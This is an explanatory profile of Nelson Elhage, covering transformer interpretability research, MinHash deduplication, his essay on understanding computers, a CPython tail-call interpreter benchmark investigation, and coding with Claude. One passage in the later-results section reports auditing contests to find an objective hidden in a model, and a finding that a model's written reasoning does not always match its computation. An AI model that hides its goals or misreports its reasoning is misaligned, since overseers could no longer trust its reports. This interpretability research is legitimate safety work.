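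When the team trained a larger network to store up to 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the features formed regular shapes. Over a wide range of sparsity, these were opposite pairs, as in the example above, with two features to a dimension. At other levels, they were triangles, tetrahedra or pentagons. Some of these shapes are also solutions to the physics problem of how electrons spread out on a sphere. The researchers thought that superposition probably occurs in real networks but were much less sure about the geometry, which was "too elegant to be true". Groups at Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the main results.

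Elhage had a larger research role in this paper than in the earlier ones. Olah suggested the toy model, and Elhage ran the basic experiments. Elhage also noticed that networks tended to settle at half a dimension per feature, and he helped show that a network can compute with features while they are in superposition. Tristan Hume worked mainly on ways to undo superposition, and the mathematician and computer scientist Martin Wattenberg introduced the exact calculations for simple cases.

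### Two attempts to find meaningful units

Earlier in 2022, the team had tried to build a transformer whose neurons were easier to interpret. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the nonlinear function in the MLP layers to one that *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a forum discussion of the paper, gives as

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with most going to the largest numbers. A softmax linear unit multiplies each number by its share, so inputs of 4 and 1 become about 3.8 and 0.05, and a strongly active neuron suppresses weaker ones. This discourages the network from spreading a feature over many neurons. The abstract of *Softmax Linear Units* reports that in blinded tests, substantially more neurons responded to something people could name, with little or no loss of performance. The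 team also found signs that the change made some features clearer by hiding others more deeply, so it did not remove superposition.

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, which Elhage published with Robert Lasenby and Olah in 2023, corrected part of the account in his blog post. In theory, the individual numbers in the residual stream should have no special meaning, but in trained models some positions hold unusually large values. The three researchers ruled out the rescaling step between layers and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes. They tentatively attributed the large values to Adam, a standard training algorithm that adjusts its step size separately for each number.

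### Later results and doubts about the agenda

Other researchers soon found a more promising way to deal with superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Ideally, each number corresponds to one feature. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, inspired by the toy models, showed that the method could recover known features from artificial data, but their first results on a language model were inconclusive. In 2023 Anthropic applied it successfully to a small transformer. The features the autoencoder found were much easier to interpret than the model's neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

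Experiments with the board game Othello also tested the idea that features are directions, and supported it. Researchers had trained a transformer on Othello moves and could not read the state of the board from its activations with a simple linear method. Olah suggested that they were looking for the wrong features. Nanda then found that the model represented each square as "mine" or "my opponent's", rather than black or white, and that the linear method worked for those features. In 2025 Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore reported strong superposition in several openly available language models. But they treated each token as a feature, so their result does not show how the models store more abstract concepts.

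By 2025 Anthropic could trace some of the steps a large model takes to reach an answer. In TWIML AI's *Exploring the "Biology" of LLMs with Circuit Tracing with Emmanuel Ameisen*, Ameisen, an Anthropic researcher, describes a model that, while writing a rhyming poem, selected the word "rabbit" before composing the line that ended with it. The team could also change the model's behaviour by altering the pathways it had identified, which is better evidence than a correlation that those pathways affect the behaviour.

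Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, had nevertheless given up the field's most ambitious goal. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, says Nanda no longer sees a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Nanda says he has become "a big convert to probes", simple tools that check a model's activations for one thing. He wants developers to combine several imperfect methods.

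He does not think the research has failed. Partial understanding can still help developers test models, monitor them and investigate incidents, and no other approach can guarantee safety either. Nanda points to contests at Anthropic in which teams searched for an objective organisers had hidden in a model, and teams with sparse autoencoders won. Another reason to continue is that Ameisen's team found that the reasoning a model writes out does not always match the computation behind its answer, so people who read only the text can miss what the model did.

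## Pretraining, performance work and the view that computers can be understood

Elhage later left interpretability for pretraining. He still listed this as his job on his website in June 2026, but did not say when he moved or what he does on the team. *Towards Monosemanticity*, the interpretability team's October 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders, does not list him as an author, but he may still have been on the team then, since members don't necessarily work on every paper.

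Elhage's blog post *Finding near-duplicates with Jaccard similarity and MinHash* explains a published method for finding near-copies of documents, a step in preparing training data. The post does not describe Anthropic's own practice. Much of the training text comes from the web, where the same page often appears several times with small differences. OpenAI removed such near-copies from GPT-3's training data to improve the model and keep it from fitting that data too closely.

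Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, since a million documents form about 500 billion pairs. The method first treats each document as a set of features, such as the words in it. The similarity of two sets A and B is the number of features they share, divided by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

"The cat sat down" and "the cat sat up" share three words out of five, so J = 0.6.

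A hash function then turns each word into an effectively random number, always the same one for the same word. The computer keeps only the smallest number from each document. Each of the five words is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two documents' minimums match only if that word is "the", "cat" or "sat", which appear in both documents, so they match with probability 3/5, which is J.

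Ten hash functions give each document a signature of ten numbers, and a computer can group documents with identical signatures without comparing pairs. Two documents with similarity J share a group with probability J¹⁰. This is 0.6% for the two sentences about the cat, 50% for documents with a similarity of 0.93, and 90% at 0.99. Elhage is fairly sure that OpenAI used this version. To catch looser copies, a programmer can compute 20 numbers per document, divide them into four sets of five, and compare any documents that agree on at least one set. Two documents agree on at least one set with probability 1 − (1 − J⁵)⁴, or about 28% for the two sentences. Elhage had not tried this variant. He had never come across MinHash before he worked in AI, though he had thought he knew most common algorithmic tricks.

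### "Computers can be understood"

Elhage explained why he investigates things this way in *Computers can be understood*, an essay he wrote before he joined Anthropic. He argues that "essentially any question I might care to ask" about computers has an answer that a determined person can find and understand. He accepts that nobody fully understands every layer of a modern web application, from the transistors to the operating system, the browser and the program itself. But he thinks a person can understand all the layers in outline, and any one of them as deeply as a task requires.

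His main reason is that computers follow strict rules. Each layer's behavior can mostly be predicted from the layer below, so someone who keeps investigating will find an explanation. The information is usually available, too. Much software is open source, and Intel publishes thousands of pages about its processors. Where source code and documentation are insufficient, engineers can reverse-engineer a system by experiment, and often somebody already has.

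He also believes that most systems have a small core of principles that generates or organises their behaviour. For years he memorised when to put quotation marks around things in bash, a language for giving commands to Unix systems. Eventually he read the manual to learn the steps bash follows to expand a command, and their order. This arguably gave him more details to remember, but they were easier to retain and helped him with cases he had not seen.

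A good mental model lets a programmer reason backwards from very little evidence. If a crash shows that a field was empty, the programmer can list the few places in the code that set the field and rule them out one by one. Elhage has watched senior Linux developers find a bug this way from a single crash log. At Oracle he met engineers who worked on the Solaris operating system and aimed to explain every kernel crash from one report.

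Elhage writes in the essay that he has become very uncomfortable with systems he does not understand, and that he once failed at a small job because of it. He wanted to set up a single web address using Amazon's Lambda service, which he had never used. He thinks he could have copied a tutorial and finished in about half an hour, but he insisted on understanding every component, opened some 30 pages of documentation, and gave up with nothing that worked. He later built Llama, his distributed compilation tool, on the same service. He has also spent days isolating bugs that a newer version of the software had already fixed. He writes that engineers who read source code easily, himself included, tend to undervalue documentation and may write worse documentation than the average engineer. He advises trying the easy approach first.

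The argument works best for kernels, as Elhage partly acknowledges. A kernel has few layers beneath it and behaves mostly deterministically, whereas explaining a large distributed system takes far more data. The argument applies even less well to language models, because although their arithmetic follows strict rules, their algorithms came from training, and nothing guarantees that a small set of principles organises them.

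### Python's tail-call interpreter

In early 2025 Elhage became curious, "and perhaps slightly obsessed", about a surprising improvement to the programming language Python. CPython, the standard version of Python, translates a program into bytecode, a list of simple instructions such as "add the top two numbers on the stack". An interpreter, written in C, then reads the instructions one at a time and runs the code that handles each one.

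In the simplest design, the interpreter is a loop that fetches an instruction, jumps to its handler, and goes back to the top, so every instruction passes through the same jump. Processors save time by predicting where jumps will lead. According to Alden's *Python interpreter adds tail calls* (2025), an article on the Linux news site LWN, a single shared jump quickly exhausts their ability to predict. CPython therefore normally used "computed gotos", which give each handler its own jump to the next one. The processor can then base its predictions on which instructions tend to follow which.

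Both designs put all the handlers into one enormous function, which compilers find hard to optimise. In February 2025 Ken Jin, one of Python's developers, added an interpreter in which each handler is a small function that ends by calling the next. Ordinary calls would soon use up the stack, because the computer has to record where each one should return. But if a call is the last thing a function does, known as a tail call, the compiler can turn it into a plain jump, which needs no record. Compilers used to do this only some of the time, which was too risky for Python. Newer compilers accept an annotation, `musttail`, that makes compilation fail if they cannot turn the call into a jump. A second annotation stops the functions from needlessly saving and restoring the processor's registers, which had made Ken Jin's first version slower than the old interpreter.

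The new interpreter seemed to make Python 9–15% faster on average. The baseline was the same Python built with the compiler Clang 19 but without the new interpreter, according to the release notes Willison quotes in *python-build-standalone now has Python 3.14.0a5*.

Elhage knew enough about processors and compilers to be puzzled by so large a gain. For about three weeks he built, timed and disassembled dozens of versions of Python. *Performance of the Python 3.14 tail-call interpreter*, his account of the work, compares them with a build from the previous version of the compiler, Clang 18, using computed gotos:

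| Build | Intel server | Apple M1 laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Clang 19, computed gotos | 9% slower | 12% slower |
| Clang 19, computed gotos, with a workaround | 1% faster | 2% slower |
| Clang 19, tail calls | 3% faster | no difference |
| GCC, computed gotos | 2% faster | not tested |

With Clang 19, the new interpreter was about 12% faster than the old one on both machines, much as the Python developers had reported. But most of the difference arose because the old interpreter ran slower when compiled with Clang 19 than with Clang 18. Elhage put the real gain at 1–5%, depending on the setup.

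The fault was in LLVM, which Clang is built on. A function with hundreds of computed gotos takes a lot of computation to analyse, so LLVM temporarily merges them into one jump and copies the jump back into each handler at the end. LLVM 19 introduced a limit on this copying, because in some programs it took far too much time or memory. CPython's interpreter exceeded the limit, so LLVM left the jumps merged, which undid the whole optimisation. Elhage counted the jumps in the machine code and found 332 with Clang 18 and three with Clang 19. When he raised the limit, the old interpreter ran at its earlier speed again.

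The new interpreter needed compiler features that arrived only in Clang 19, so nobody could test it with Clang 18. This made the mistake much harder to notice.

Clang 19 also left only three jumps in the version of CPython built with the simple loop, which programmers can still choose. That version ran only 2% slower than the Clang 18 baseline, while the version with computed gotos ran 9% slower. Sharing a jump therefore seems to slow the interpreter by about 2%, in line with recent research on modern processors. Elhage could not explain the rest of the slowdown. He also found that Clang 18 automatically copies the jump into the simple loop's handlers, so computed gotos may be unnecessary with that compiler. GCC, another widely used compiler, still needs them.

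He did not blame Python's developers. Their measurements were accurate, and without the new interpreter, people who built Python with Clang 19 would have had a slower program. The mistake was to assume the result held more generally. Elhage says every benchmark depends on a "theory of performance", a set of assumptions about what affects speed and how test results relate to ordinary use. He sees the same problem in machine learning. When a paper reports an improvement, Anthropic's researchers often ask first what baseline it used, because badly tuned baselines explain "a surprising fraction of supposed improvements".

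The investigation supports the essay's claim that a determined person can trace such a problem through several layers of software. It took weeks, though, and Elhage admits he went much deeper than necessary. Another project had already reported the LLVM bug, but for five months nobody seems to have connected it with CPython. Elhage thinks such regressions are practically inevitable when so many fast-changing projects depend on one another. He therefore welcomes `musttail`, which lets programmers require an optimisation instead of hoping the compiler will apply it.

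LLVM's developers merged a fix shortly after Elhage published. In *I'm Sorry for Python's tail-calling Interpreter's Results*, published on 8 March, Ken Jin (2025) thanked Elhage and took "full personal responsibility" for the error. Jin lowered the estimated speedup to 3–5%, but was unsure of this figure because he had to compare results from different compilers.

In December Ken Jin partly withdrew the apology in *Python 3.15's interpreter for Windows x86-64 should hopefully be 15% faster* (2025), which reported a gain of about 5% on Apple's newer computers and about 15% on Windows. The Windows figure does not contradict Elhage's result, because it was measured with Microsoft's compiler and against the simple loop. Ken Jin now suspects that most of the gain comes from breaking up the interpreter's main function, which had grown to about 12,000 lines. Compilers avoid enlarging a function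 of that size, so they sometimes did not inline even trivial functions in it.

Python's developers were confident enough to adopt the design more widely. Python 3.15, released on 9 October 2026, uses it in the official 64-bit version for Windows. Ken Jin Ooi (2026), writing under his full name in the abstract of a September 2026 conference talk, gives the overall improvement as 2–15% and says the design is more resilient to certain compiler bugs.

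### Writing software with Claude

Around the turn of 2025, Elhage used Anthropic's model Claude to speed up his note-taking software. He keeps his notes in an application called Obsidian and sometimes edits them in Emacs, a programmable text editor. The Emacs add-on that connects the two scanned every note repeatedly, and as his collection grew, opening a note could freeze the editor for a minute or more. In *Building personal software with Claude*, Elhage describes asking the model to rewrite the slow part in Rust, a much faster language.

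Claude 3.5 Sonnet read about 1,000 lines of code, found the 200 or so relevant lines, and produced about 150 lines of Rust that worked the first time. It then wrote the code to connect the new program to Emacs, which had one small bug that it fixed when asked. In one case, the scan time fell from 90 seconds to about 15 milliseconds. The project took roughly an afternoon, and Elhage wrote almost none of the code.

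Elhage had expected little more than a better way to search documentation. Although he worked at Anthropic, his expectations were "substantially out of date", and he concluded that the only way to keep up was to keep trying the models, even on tasks he expected them to fail. He also noticed that his amazement soon faded. The task began to look to him like mere translation, and many of his own projects were hundreds of times larger. He judged that the models, which are now about two years old, were still much worse than expert programmers and could not yet do his job.

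He worked with Claude differently from the way his essay describes. He did not check how closely the Rust code matched the original and planned to do so only if he noticed a bug. Instead, he divided the work at points where he could test the results. For example, the Rust program produced a list of notes and tags, which he could inspect before asking for the Emacs code that used it. He compares this to designing a system and handing well-defined parts to a junior engineer.

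Elhage expected insight and good design to become more valuable, at least for a while. Models could generate thousands of lines of code for a few cents, but no human would understand them, and the models of the time were worse at debugging and maintaining code than at writing it. Programmers might also write more code that they could easily delete, and ask a later model to start again.

The project revived a pleasure he had mostly lost since college, when he and his friends wrote small programs for themselves. He had largely stopped because modern software involved so many tedious details, such as logging in to Google's services from a program or moving to a new version of a JavaScript framework. He hoped Claude could handle these and keep him from getting stuck on them out of "obsessive perfectionism."

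In the same post he says AI models are improving exponentially, but he discusses only the consequences for programming. He does not state a position on AI risk, safety or governance in the post or on his website, and his employer's statements on those subjects are not evidence of his views.
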